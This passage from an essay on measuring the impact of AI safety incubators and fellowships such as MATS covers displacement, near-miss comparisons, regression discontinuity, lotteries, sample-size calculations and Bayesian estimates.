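Kidd would prefer an independent evaluator to a funder's private review, but thinks it would need people with a deep understanding of AI safety strategy, who are scarce. He would fund one himself if he didn't have a conflict of interest. Judging whether research makes AI safer does take expertise, but finding out whether rejected applicants ended up in the same jobs a year later takes much less.

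The audit has already prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, to publish an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good gives a response rate, tries to allow for people who didn't reply, reports a full cost per outcome and chose its measures before sending the survey. It still has no comparison group, but it plans to follow up rejected applicants for its next cohort.

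### A comparison group from EAGx

The closest example of a comparison group comes from outside the 17 programmes. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) studied EAGx, a series of conferences for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that many AI safety workers and donors come from. They compared changes among attendees with changes among people who didn't attend, a method called *difference-in-differences*.

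Suppose attendees spent 4 hours a week on volunteering before a conference and 6 hours afterwards, while the comparison group went from 3 hours to 4. The estimated effect is

$$(6-4)-(4-3)=1\text{ hour a week.}$$

Surveying only attendees would have suggested that the conference added two hours. Subtracting the other group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, and this works even though attendees started out more active. The method fails if attendees were already about to become more active, which might be why they signed up. EAGx has an admissions process, so Fodor and Tidmarsh could have compared accepted applicants with rejected ones, who had also wanted to go, but they didn't.

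### Can participants judge their own counterfactual?

Most of the evidence about individual AI safety organisations depends on founders knowing what they would have done without a programme. Evaluators of job training have tested whether participants can judge this, using some schemes that ran randomised trials and also asked trainees how much they had gained.

One way to estimate how much each trainee gained is to compare subgroups. If a trial shows that training raised earnings a lot for older women and hardly at all for young men, older women should rate it more highly than young men do. Another way is to assume that training doesn't change people's rank in earnings. Researchers then match someone who earns more than 70% of trainees with someone who earns more than 70% of the untrained group, and the difference in their earnings is the estimated effect.

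Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared the estimated effects of three American employment programmes with participants' own judgements. In two of the programmes, the judgements had essentially no relationship with the estimates. In the third, Connecticut's Jobs First, they found a modest relationship, mainly among older participants, and they suspect a better-worded question explains it.

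Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, examined data from one of the two programmes where self-assessment failed. Trainees gave better ratings if they had received more intensive services, were doing well afterwards or had improved since they started. These are natural clues to use, but none of them shows what would have happened without the programme. Someone who enrols just after losing a job will usually be earning more a year later, with or without training.

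If AI safety founders reason the same way, those whose organisations succeed will give their programme the most credit, and intensive programmes will receive more credit than light ones. That would cast doubt on the statement that Apollo would not exist without MATS, and on the high ratings Catalyze's participants gave it. Unlike job trainees, founders may also want another introduction or reference from the people who sent the survey, which gives them a reason to be generous.

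A trial of cash grants and business training for unemployed young people in Africa, a setting closer to founding, is a counterexample. Jakiela and co-authors found that participants held "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how the support affected the kind of work people did. It may be easier to imagine whether you would have started a business than how much you would have earned. But people can be right about a programme's effect on a group without knowing which members it affected. Ten founders might correctly think that an incubator caused four of their organisations, and all ten might believe that theirs was one of the four.

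Founders' accounts are most useful when they include facts that others can check, such as who introduced two co-founders or when one of them quit a job. For this reason, Mehta's history of Coordinal is more informative than a rating out of ten. BlueDot avoided relying on memory by using old application forms, but applicants write those forms to impress selectors. Someone who exaggerated their commitment to AI safety to win a place would later seem to have been likely to enter the field anyway, so the programme would get too little credit.

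## If a programme causes an organisation to exist, does the field gain one?

Even if a founder is right that their organisation would not exist without an incubator, the field may have gained less than one organisation. The new organisation's money, staff and founder might otherwise have gone to other AI safety work. Taking resources that another organisation or person would have had is called *displacement*.

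Suppose an incubator causes a five-person organisation to exist. The founder and two staff leave other AI safety organisations, and the other two come from outside the field. If the old employers can't replace the three who left, the field has gained two people. If the organisation's $750,000 grant would also have let another safety team hire three outsiders, the field is one person smaller than it would have been without the incubator. But if the old employers recruit replacements from outside the field and the funder increases its total spending to cover the grant, the field gains five people.

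A headcount misses how useful the work is. The gain to the field is

$$G=V-(M+S+F),$$

where $V$ is the value of the new organisation's work, $M$ is the value of what its money would have paid other people to do, and $S$ and $F$ are the value of what its staff and founder would otherwise have done for the field. An organisation that brings in nobody new can still be worthwhile if its people do better work there than they did before.

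The work a founder would otherwise have done is easy to overlook, because no existing organisation visibly closes when it is lost. Mehta left a job outside AI safety before starting Coordinal, but might have joined an existing safety organisation instead. Someone else may also do the new organisation's work anyway. Mehta found that AI companies usually build the tools safety researchers need, and build them faster than a small outside team can. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made some of Coordinal's early software redundant.

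### Two questions about a placement

The same problem arises when a fellowship helps someone get a job. The auditor who examined 17 talent programmes proposed a two-part test, under which a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got the job anyway and nobody as good would have filled it. The table shows that this test can be slightly too strict, because one hire can lead to others.

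| | Nobody as good would have filled the role | Someone as good would have filled it |
|---|---|---|
| The person would have worked outside the field | The field gains a person | No gain, unless the runner-up takes another safety job that would have stayed empty |
| The person would have had another safety job | No gain, unless a newcomer fills that job | No gain |

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2025) has come closest to answering the second question. It sends hiring managers lists of candidates, and by mid-2025 it had counted 15 cases that year in which someone took a role that "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". In each case, the person hadn't applied by another route and the employer wasn't already considering them. This is good evidence that the employer would not otherwise have hired that person, but weaker evidence that the job would have stayed empty, because the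 employer might have chosen a runner-up or kept looking. It also doesn't show that the person would have stayed out of the field.

Employers often find someone else. De Santis (2026) reports in an 80,000 Hours job announcement that roughly half the people eventually hired for roles the service searches for were never in its database. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) describes a survey of 91 organisations about its job board. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, about 21% of top candidates came through the board. Neither figure shows how good the next-best candidate for a particular job was.

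A trial in Côte d'Ivoire, reported in *Creating New Positions?* (Crépon and Premand, 2018), measured both parts of the test. The government paid young people about $54 a month to train in small firms, and the researchers randomly chose which applicants got a place and which firms received apprentices. Of those who took up a place, 26% would otherwise have been in a traditional apprenticeship. For each apprentice they received through the programme, firms took on 0.23 fewer traditional apprentices.

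Crépon and Premand conclude that each placement created between 0.74 and 0.77 of a new apprenticeship. Multiplying these two remaining shares to get 0.57 would count some losses twice, because a young person who gives up a traditional apprenticeship leaves a place that someone else can take. The later version, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Subsidized Dual Apprenticeships* (Crépon and Premand, 2024), also reports little crowding out in firms.

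Even so, the programme reduced the new apprentices' earnings from other work by 25%, although the payments made up for this. AI safety founders may also have to give up useful work, which the field loses even if a grant replaces their salary.

### When help for one person harms another

Displacement was much more serious in a French trial of job-search help for young graduates. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job-seekers to be offered help, from none to all. They then chose at random who in each area would get the offer.

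After eight months, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people without one in the same area, according to the research centre J-PAL. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job-seekers in areas where nobody received an offer. Compared with those areas, the gain from an offer was therefore about 0.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the most competitive job markets, people without an offer were 7.7 points less likely to have a long-term job. After a year, even the advantage over people in the same area had gone.

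Only 35% of people with an offer enrolled. If displacement affected everyone equally, those who enrolled gained about 5 points while everyone else lost about 2.

Near-miss comparisons and lotteries can overstate what the field gains from an incubator, because they usually compare applicants who are competing with each other. Suppose two equally good teams want the only available grant, so each has a 50% chance of getting it. If an incubator admits one of them and the funder always backs the incubator's graduates, the gap between the teams becomes 100 percentage points. The admitted team has gained 50 points, the rejected team has lost 50, and the field still has one funded team.

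The French researchers could detect this because their study included areas where nobody received help. AI safety has no such areas, since most of its organisations apply to the same few funders. An evaluator would instead have to trace where a new organisation's money and staff came from, and what happened to the organisations that lost them.

### Can a programme bring in new money?

An incubator displaces less if it attracts funders who would not otherwise have supported the field. There is some evidence that startup accelerators attract new investors. Fehder and Hochberg studied 59 accelerators that opened in 38 American metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2013, comparing each area with similar ones. In areas that gained an accelerator, the annual number of early venture capital deals outside the accelerator rose by 104%, according to a summary by Ksiazkiewicz. The number of investors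 rose by 97%, and most of the new ones were local.

Boulder, Colorado, averaged 4.8 early-stage software and IT deals a year in the three years before the accelerator Techstars opened there in 2007, and 10.7 a year from then until 2013. Techstars graduates accounted for 2.3 of the 5.9 additional deals a year. Fehder and Hochberg credit the other 3.6 to investors the accelerator helped attract. This may overstate the accelerator's effect, because comparing Boulder with its own past can't show how much investment would have grown anyway.

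The comparison with similar areas is stronger, but Fehder and Hochberg do not claim that it proves cause and effect. People may open accelerators where they expect start-ups to do well. Investors may also have moved money from other cities, which would make the accelerator's effect look larger if those cities were in the comparison group. The growth in local investors makes it less likely that this explains the whole increase. *The Effect of Accelerators on the Regional Entrepreneurial Ecosystem*, an NBER statement on the project's results, warns that policies which seem to help individual firms can have unclear or even negative effects on a region.

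Funding founders directly can also attract other founders. Samila and Sorenson, in *Venture Capital, Entrepreneurship, and Economic Growth*, found that an increase in the supply of venture capital in an American metropolitan area led to more new firms than the investors funded. They suggest that some people start firms because they expect to raise money later, while others learn how to start one by working at funded companies. An incubator therefore can't assume that attracting more founders gives it an advantage over grants.

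For an AI safety incubator, the source of the money matters more than the amount. An investor who would otherwise have bought shares in a games company adds to the field's resources, while a grant from a safety funder with a fixed budget mostly redistributes resources the field already has.

### What is AI safety short of?

Displacement also depends on what the field lacks. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field. Research fellowships alone expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026, but organisations struggled to find grantmakers, experienced operations staff, people to run field-building programmes, and senior researchers who could supervise the fellows.

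If this is right, a new organisation that hires a junior researcher probably takes little from other organisations, because many other junior researchers are looking for work. One that hires an experienced research manager may leave several people elsewhere without supervision. A count of jobs created would not show this difference. An incubator could do more for the field by bringing in an experienced manager from another industry than by helping another safety organisation hire one who already works in AI safety.

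Żurek found no solid evidence that there are too few founders. Żurek roughly guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, and that perhaps only a few of these have much impact. There may be too few good founders, or enough of them but too little support. Żurek had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving, so the review is a useful guide to what people in the field believe but does not measure shortages.

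The evidence on funding is also mixed. According to Żurek, well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety probably comes from Coefficient Giving. Mehta describes the nonprofit side as having "effectively one big funder", whom founders must convince. If that funder had a fixed budget, each new grant would displace another. But Żurek also reports that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, and that they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack time to assess them. A new proposal may then take grantmakers' time, rather than money, away from another proposal.

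Żurek expected Anthropic's stock market listing to bring in more money than the field was ready to manage. Anthropic went public in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If much of its shareholders' new wealth reaches AI safety, new organisations will take less funding from existing ones, but they may compete harder for grantmakers' time and experienced staff.

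More grants may not help if each is too small. Coordinal's $125,000 had to cover computing and contractors as well as pay, and Mehta says the rest could not have paid two Bay Area salaries for more than six months. Mehta thinks such grants may do net harm, because they keep founders trying without giving them enough to do the work. The better accelerators in Baek and Hegde's study seemed to help weak start-ups give up earlier, since those start-ups closed sooner.

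Small grants can still be worthwhile. Luthien's first $190,000 was enough for more than a year, and a small grant can pay for a test of whether an idea works. The risk is greatest when a project needs far more money to produce a result that could persuade the next funder.

### Would encouraging more founders help?

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that the field needs more founders. He says one good founder can recruit, train and employ many people, but AI safety gives researchers more status and often better pay. According to the essay, applications from would-be MATS mentors were growing by 50% a year, while the number of working researchers was growing by 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be about six times as large after eight years. Kidd wants it to be 10 to 100 times as large in that time, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year.

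These numbers support the case for faster growth, but they don't show that the growth must come from new organisations. One critic replied that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other large employers could absorb many more people. Kidd thinks a great founder would achieve more by starting a research organisation or training programme. Another critic thought such multiplier effects were easy to overestimate, because people often drift towards easier problems that don't matter.

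Some outside evidence supports Kidd's view. González-Uribe and colleagues found that moves to other accelerated firms did not explain the later career gains of accelerated start-ups' employees. They think the most likely cause is that the employees had learned something. A new safety organisation could similarly train people for the rest of the field, if they stay in it.

The first critic worried mainly about quality. If a field attracts many people and then rejects them, some will learn to imitate what selectors look for, making good applicants harder to identify. Kidd answered that MATS had raised its standards with every programme, and that its acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The falling rate doesn't prove that standards rose, because it would also fall if MATS attracted many more weak applicants.

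Kidd's better evidence is that mentors' ratings had risen, as had scores on a programming test. The critic replied that newer mentors mainly wanted machine learning skills, and claimed that half of recent fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disputed this, but agreed that the average fellow probably spent more time on experiments and less on strategy than three years earlier. Fellows may therefore have improved at engineering while getting worse at strategy.

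A survey by 80,000 Hours suggests that growth can bring in weaker applicants without overwhelming employers. Organisations reported more low-quality candidates from the 80,000 Hours job board than in 2024 and had to spend time filtering them out, but their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10.

The critic also feared that young people encouraged to found "AI safety" organisations would end up building training environments, simulated tasks that AI companies use to make their models more capable. Kidd knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. The critic pointed out that this business had only recently become very profitable, and expected many more such companies within one or two years. Mehta's experience lends the concern some support. Founders in 5050's AI track found that investors mostly wanted security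 software, which is different from making AI more capable, and that they had to give up much of their safety vision to get strong funding.

Incubators could help resolve some of this disagreement by publishing how many promising founders they turn away for lack of space and how many places they leave empty for lack of good applicants. Empty places would suggest that founders are scarce. If incubators turn away many strong teams that then fail to raise money, a shortage of funding or support is more likely.

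To test whether quality has fallen, the same assessors could rate old and new MATS applications without knowing the year, scoring technical skill and understanding of AI risk separately. Applicants now have better AI tools to help them write, so recorded interviews or supervised tests would be more reliable where they exist. A list of every organisation founded by a programme's alumni, including those that closed, would show how many now mainly help AI companies build more capable models. Kidd and the critics would need to agree on the categories before anyone sorted the organisations.

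The critic offered Kidd a bet on how well a group of newer organisations would turn out after five years, judged by a small panel of trusted people. The result would help show who was better at judging organisations. But a win for Kidd wouldn't show that encouragement had produced those organisations, because their founders might have started them anyway. The bet also wouldn't settle whether safety work inside AI companies is useful. If the critic is right that such work achieves little, a programme could pass both parts of the placement test and still do little for safety.

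## How could a programme measure its own effect?

An incubator that rejects most applicants already has much of what it needs to estimate its effect: the rejected applicants' names and scores, and the dates of its decisions. It usually lacks a plan that it committed to before anyone knew the results. The steps below are for an incubator, but a fellowship could follow them with small changes.

### Fix the outcomes before looking

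The programme should first publish a dated document stating what it will measure, whom it will compare and how it will analyse the data. Otherwise staff can look at several results and report the best one. If a programme with no effect tests four unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1-0.95^4$, about 19%. The document should therefore name one main outcome and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

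A sensible main outcome is whether an applicant's organisation is operating 18 months after the admission decision. The 18 months have to run from the decision date for everyone, because rejected applicants have no graduation date. Counting from graduation would give alumni of a three-month programme three extra months.

| Outcome at 18 months | Rule to fix in advance | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
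| Organisation operating | A founder works on it full-time, with evidence of activity in the past three months. A merger counts once, and a founder's next AI safety organisation counts as a success | Deciding case by case whether something like Coordinal's merger counts as survival |
| Staff | Paid full-time equivalents, with people who left other AI safety organisations listed separately | Treating a transfer within the field as growth |
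| Independent funding | Yes or no: six months of money from a source that neither pays for the programme nor belongs to its investor network | Counting the programme's own label, or one huge grant, as success |
| Expert-rated work | Two experts score each applicant's best piece of work without knowing who got in. Applicants with no work get the lowest score | Averaging only over the organisations that survived |

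Many incubator applicants apply alone, so the study should follow people rather than teams. It should also report the number of distinct organisations, because a count based on founders would include an organisation with two co-founders twice.

Staff should record the month each organisation started and check everyone again after 36 months. A gap at 18 months that has closed by then would suggest that the programme mostly led people to start organisations sooner.

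### Ask what happens after a rejection

Before making any decisions, the programme should ask applicants what they will do if it rejects them. It should ask for facts that can be checked later, such as whether they have left their job, whether they have a co-founder, and which other programmes they have applied to. Applicants can then estimate the percentage chance that they will be running an organisation in 18 months if they get in, and if they don't.

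Asking participants afterwards how they would have done without the programme is less reliable. In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2016) asked entrants in the Nigerian grant competition how they would have done if the draw had gone the other way. Winners overestimated how much winning had improved their chances of running a business. Losers were fairly accurate, though the true effect was so close to its maximum that it may have been hard to overestimate. Both groups overestimated how much winning helped a firm grow, and their answers did not show which kinds of entrant gained most.

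Applicants also have reasons to exaggerate. Some will say they would go ahead without the programme, to look determined, and others will say they can't manage without it, to look like a good use of a place. Selectors shouldn't see these answers until they have decided whom to accept, and the programme should promise this on the form.

A few outsiders who know the field but have no stake in the programme should then read the applications and estimate each person's chance of founding something if rejected. For people the programme does reject, everyone can later see how good these forecasts were. Write $\bar f_A$ and $\bar f_N$ for the average forecast for admitted applicants and near misses, and $\bar Y_N$ for the share of near misses who did found something. A corrected estimate of what admitted applicants would have done alone is

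$$\bar f_A-(\bar f_N-\bar Y_N).$$

Suppose outsiders gave near misses a 50% chance of founding an organisation without the programme and admitted applicants a 60% chance, but only 35% of near misses founded one. The outsiders were 15 points too optimistic about near misses, so the corrected forecast for admitted applicants is 45%. If 65% of admitted applicants are running an organisation, the programme's estimated effect is 20 points. A plain comparison with near misses would have given 30. The correction assumes that outsiders are equally over-optimistic about both groups, which is doubtful but much easier to defend than assuming that the groups are identical.

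Adjusting for good forecasts also reduces the number of people a study needs. If forecasts have a correlation of $r$ with outcomes, the required sample shrinks by a fraction of about $r^2$, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by a quarter.

### Keep the scores and trace everyone

Each selector should score applicants independently before discussion, and the programme should keep those raw scores, the final ranking and the reason for every exception. Two selectors can give the same score while looking for different things, and the meaning of a score can drift as panels change. Written criteria help, as does checking how much selectors' scores for the same applicant differ.

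New applicants can consent to research on the application form. Past applicants gave their details for a different purpose, so the programme needs either fresh consent or a documented legal basis. For both groups, the programme should replace names with codes before the analysis and publish only totals.

On the day it makes its decisions, the programme should freeze a list of near misses, such as the 15 highest-ranked rejected finalists. Anyone on the list who gets in later should stay on it, because moving the most persistent people into the admitted group would bias the comparison.

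Eighteen months later, a researcher looks up everyone on LinkedIn, company registers, grant databases and publication lists, spending the same time on each person. Staff will have private information about alumni, but the study can't use it unless someone gathers the same information about near misses. The researcher deletes any mention of the programme and passes the records to a coder, who decides whether each person meets the definitions without knowing who got in. A second coder repeats a fifth of the cases, and the programme reports how often the two coders agree.

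Public records can be badly wrong about which startups survived, as they were when Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee traced applicants to Start-Up Chile. An incubator can check its records by paying random samples of accepted and rejected applicants to correct them.

If tracing and coding take an hour and a half per person, 186 people take about 280 hours, or seven weeks of one person's time. At $70 an hour, that costs about $20,000.

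### Which comparison to make

The table compares five designs, starting with the cheapest.

| Design | What it estimates | Main weakness | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made at application | The effect on everyone admitted, including the strongest | Depends on the forecasters | A few hours per forecaster for each cohort |
| Near-miss comparison | The effect on applicants similar to the near misses | Selectors may have seen real differences that they didn't record | Weeks of tracing; can use past cohorts |
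| Regression discontinuity pooled across programmes | The average effect at the admission cut-off | Needs scores that really decided admission, and many applicants | Tracing, plus agreement between programmes |
| Lottery among applicants near the bar | The average effect on everyone in the draw | Few people per cohort; 18-month wait | Tracing, plus slightly weaker selection |
| Lottery between a place and a grant of equal cost | Whether the programme beats cash | Doesn't show whether either beats nothing | Tracing, plus the grants |

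A programme can use a lottery to fill only some of its places. In the Nigerian competition that McKenzie studied, only applicants ranked below the automatic winners entered the draw. An incubator with 11 places could admit the five applicants it is sure about and draw the other six from 12 borderline applicants.

The programme could also tell funders that all 12 had passed the bar. Winners and losers of the draw would then have much the same endorsement, so a later gap between them would mostly reflect the programme's help rather than the effect of its endorsement on funders. Comparing applicants who narrowly passed the bar with those who narrowly missed it cannot separate these effects as cleanly.

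A lottery that gives each applicant either a place in the programme or a grant lets a funder compare the incubator with direct grants. It also suits strong applicants, since everyone in it receives one or the other.

In a pooled regression discontinuity, each programme would express its applicants' scores as distances from its own cut-off, and analysts would compare applicants only with others from the same programme and round. The result would be the average effect across programmes, so it could not show which programme was best.

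Most incubators should start by comparing participants in past cohorts with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and add forecasts from the next intake. Admitting applicants by lottery would give more convincing evidence, but a single incubator would need years to get enough people.

### Why MATS has no single cut-off

Regression discontinuity needs an admission cut-off, which MATS, the research fellowship, lacks because its mentors choose the fellows. MATS would otherwise seem to be well suited to the method, since it has far more applicants than any incubator.

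The most detailed account of how MATS selects fellows is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of web pages with no named author or publisher, hosted outside MATS's site. The pages refer to anonymised application data and to an AI coding tool's instruction file, so somebody with access to MATS's records apparently produced them with AI. They agree with MATS's own descriptions on the main points, such as the 120 fellows and 100 mentors also given in MATS's *Summer 2026*.

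The figures are inconsistent on some details. In the summary, about 600 applicants reached the mentors, while the detailed count in *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* is 804. The overall numbers are good enough to show how the process works, but the more detailed claims about scores need checking against the original data.

| Stage, summer 2026 | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
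|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's stream | 189 | 9% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 6% |
| Put on the waiting list | 63 | 3% |

The application process has one numeric cutoff. For the largest track, a language model graded each application, with research skills making up 50% of the total score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Applications with high scores went on to the mentors. A regression discontinuity at this cutoff would measure the effect of having mentors read an application, not the effect of getting a place, which comes several steps later.

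Some applicants also advanced without passing the usual screening. According to *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 14 people advanced because they did well on a coding test, and 133 because the language model had matched them with a particular stream. One mentor, Neel Nanda, runs a separate selection process.

Worse, passing the gate may hardly change a borderline applicant's chance of a place. The same page reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced normally, and none of the 892 whom the gate stopped. If so, the gate doesn't affect who takes part near the cut-off, and the fellowship's effect can't be measured there. However, *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* reports that mentors ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth, even though its text puts the rate near zero. Even if 19% is right, the gate would raise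 participation by at most 19 percentage points. A fuzzy regression discontinuity would then need about 28 times as many applicants as one in which the gate fully determined who took part ($1/0.19^2$).

Once applicants pass the gate, mentors rely heavily on their own judgement. *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compares people whom a mentor ranked with people whom none did. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked person, the ranked person had the higher score 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each mentor also applies a different standard. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant to an earlier cohort who had interviews with 12 mentors and offers from five, which was unusual.

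Finally, MATS uses mentors' rankings of applicants and applicants' rankings of streams to send each successful applicant a single offer, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Suppose a mentor with one place ranks Ana first and Ben second. Ben gets the place only if Ana goes to another mentor, so his result depends on Ana's preferences and on how other mentors ranked her.

Economists have a solution to the same problem in school systems. *Breaking Ties* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues, 2021) studies New York high schools, many of which rank applicants by their own criteria before a central algorithm assigns places. The method uses the algorithm's rules to find each school's cut-off and treats a student very close to a cut-off as equally likely to fall on either side. It then calculates each student's overall chance of a place and compares students who got a place with students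 who had the same chance but did not.

For example, take a MATS applicant who is on the borderline with two mentors, would accept either and has no chance with anyone else. If the mentors judge independently, the applicant's chance of an offer is

$$1-\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac34.$$

Out of 100 applicants with a 75% chance of admission, about 75 would get in and 25 would not, and luck would be the main difference between them. In New York, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that attending a school graded A raised maths scores modestly, by much less than a simple comparison of students suggested.

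MATS would need to save every ranking and use a matching rule that analysts could rerun. Few applicants also fall near each mentor's cut-off. With 189 ranked applicants and about 100 mentors, a typical mentor's list is short, so almost everyone on it could count as close to the cut-off. Pooling several cohorts would work better.

A simpler first study would compare the 126 people who received offers with the 63 on the waiting list, all of whom had been ranked by at least one stream. A comparison of that size could detect a difference of about 21 percentage points. Some selection bias would remain, because mentors preferred the people who received offers.

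### How many people does a study need?

Suppose 30% of near misses are running an organisation after 18 months, and the programme raises this to 50%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% *statistical power*. The standard formula for the number needed in each group, which a guide to measuring outcomes in orthopaedics applies to ankle surgery, is

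$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. With rates of 30% and 50%, the top line is about 3.72 and the bottom line 0.04, so each group needs 93 people. To detect a rise from 30% to 40%, each group needs 356. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample, because the difference is squared. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from a Cambridge research unit, gives almost the same answers, 95 and 358.

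These figures apply to a lottery, or to a near-miss comparison if the two groups really are alike. Regression discontinuity needs more people because admission and score rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them explains the outcome. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and admission, the sample must be larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

A regression discontinuity design needs more applicants than a randomised trial to detect the same effect. If the programme admits half its applicants, Schochet's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008) gives a factor of 2.75 when scores follow a bell curve and 4 when they are evenly spread. Both figures assume that outcomes rise with scores in a straight line. Analysts who don't trust that assumption use only applicants near the cut-off. Deke and Dragoset's *Statistical Power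 for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* (2012) found from four education studies that the factor is then between 9 and 17.

| Design | People per group to detect 30% v 50% | People per group to detect 30% v 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 93 | 356 |
| Regression discontinuity using all scores | 256 to 372 | 979 to 1,424 |
| Regression discontinuity using scores near the cut-off | 837 to 1,581 | 3,204 to 6,052 |

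Selective programmes do a little better than the middle row suggests because they have many rejected applicants to compare. If a programme admits 10% of applicants and scores follow a bell curve, Schochet's factor falls to 1.52, relative to a lottery that also admits 10%. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% would then take about 785 applicants, only 79 of them admitted. But this works only if the straight line fits all applicants, from the weakest to the strongest.

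Exceptions to the cut-off further increase the sample that a regression discontinuity needs. In *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, McKenzie gives an example in which a lottery needs 264 firms. A regression discontinuity that uses only scores near the cut-off needs 6,568 if clearing the cut-off raises participation by 60 percentage points rather than 100. Programmes can do these calculations for their own data with free software such as *rdpower*.

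With 11 teams in each group, the size of Catalyze Impact's pilot, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the programme raises the success rate from 30% to about 90%. If the true rise is from 30% to 50%, the chance is only about 15%. Any statistically significant estimate would then be at least double the true effect of 20 percentage points, because the gap between groups this small must reach about 41 points to be significant.

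Programmes could reach a large enough sample sooner by pooling their data. Catalyze's pilot, Seldon's latest batch and a full Constellation residency total about 23 teams. If each ran once a year at that size, together they would reach 93 teams in about four years, compared with more than eight for Catalyze alone. Including past cohorts would shorten the wait. However, researchers may need more people than the formula suggests, because co-founders succeed or fail together. If everyone in a study had paired up, 93 people would provide little more information than 47 independent ones.

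### What can a small study still show?

A study of 11 teams can't settle whether an incubator works, but a funder still has to decide whether to renew the incubator's funding. Bayesian analysis helps by combining the study's results with what informed people expected beforehand, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

Iacovone, McKenzie and Meager (2025), in *Bayesian Impact Evaluation With Informative Priors*, used Bayesian analysis to evaluate a Colombian programme that aimed to help 200 firms export. They asked academics, policymakers and the firms what effects they expected. Development Impact's *Bringing informative priors into your experiment* explains how each person received a grid of possible effects and 20 beans, and put more beans on the effects they thought likelier. Two beans on "10 to 15 points" meant a 10% chance of an effect that size. The best time to collect these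 expectations is when the design is clear but nobody has seen any results.

For an incubator, suppose that these forecasts average out at an effect of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Then 7 of 11 admitted teams are operating after 18 months, against 4 of 11 near misses. The gap is 27 points, with a standard error of about 20.5. Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives

$$\frac{10/10^2+27/20.5^2}{1/10^2+1/20.5^2}\approx 13\text{ points},$$

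with a standard deviation of 9. The cohort's results get only about a fifth of the weight, so they move the estimate by just 3 points.

The result is still useful because it raises the chance that the effect is at least 10 percentage points from 50% to about 64%. If the programme spends $100,000 per team, an effect of 10 points means that each additional organisation costs $1 million. If eight cohorts had the same results, the estimate would be 21 points and the chance of an effect of at least 10 points would be about 97%.

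How much a programme can learn about its effect depends on the outcome it measures. In Colombia, all three groups expected the programme to make firms more likely to export. The estimate was no change, with a range from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 8, which was precise enough to outweigh those expectations. The results for the value of exports barely changed what people expected, because nearly half the firms exported nothing and a few exported millions of dollars, so the average depended on a handful of firms. Money raised by AI safety organisations is probably just as uneven, so whether an organisation raised funding is a better measure than how much it raised.

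Bayesian estimates can't correct a biased comparison. If selectors picked stronger teams, the 27-point difference includes that advantage. A funder who distrusts the incubator's forecasters can start from more sceptical expectations, so the report should give the raw counts so readers can recalculate the estimate.

### Objections

*The benefit comes from a few exceptional people.* A staff member at ML4Good says the organisation runs each bootcamp mainly for the best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study of borderline applicants would miss any benefit to those three. The auditor of talent programmes replied that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That may be true, but it can't be assumed, because the Colombian accelerator ValleE helped its strongest participants most.

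Results for teams near the admission bar can show a funder whether to pay for a larger cohort, but not whether the programme should exist. To judge that, an incubator needs either forecasts and detailed histories of its strongest teams, or the lottery that assigns teams to a place or a grant. It would be hard to measure the effect even with these methods if one team in 50 produced most of the benefit, because a study might include only two or three such teams.

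Lack of time is a serious argument against waiting for a new trial, but it has little force against studying past applicants, which delays nothing. Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that advanced AI may be only a few years away, so every cohort counts, and that the fellowship's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Catalyze's pilot began in November 2024, so the 18-month results for everyone who applied already exist. A $20,000 study of them would pay for itself if it had more than a 2% chance of moving the next $1 million to something twice as valuable.

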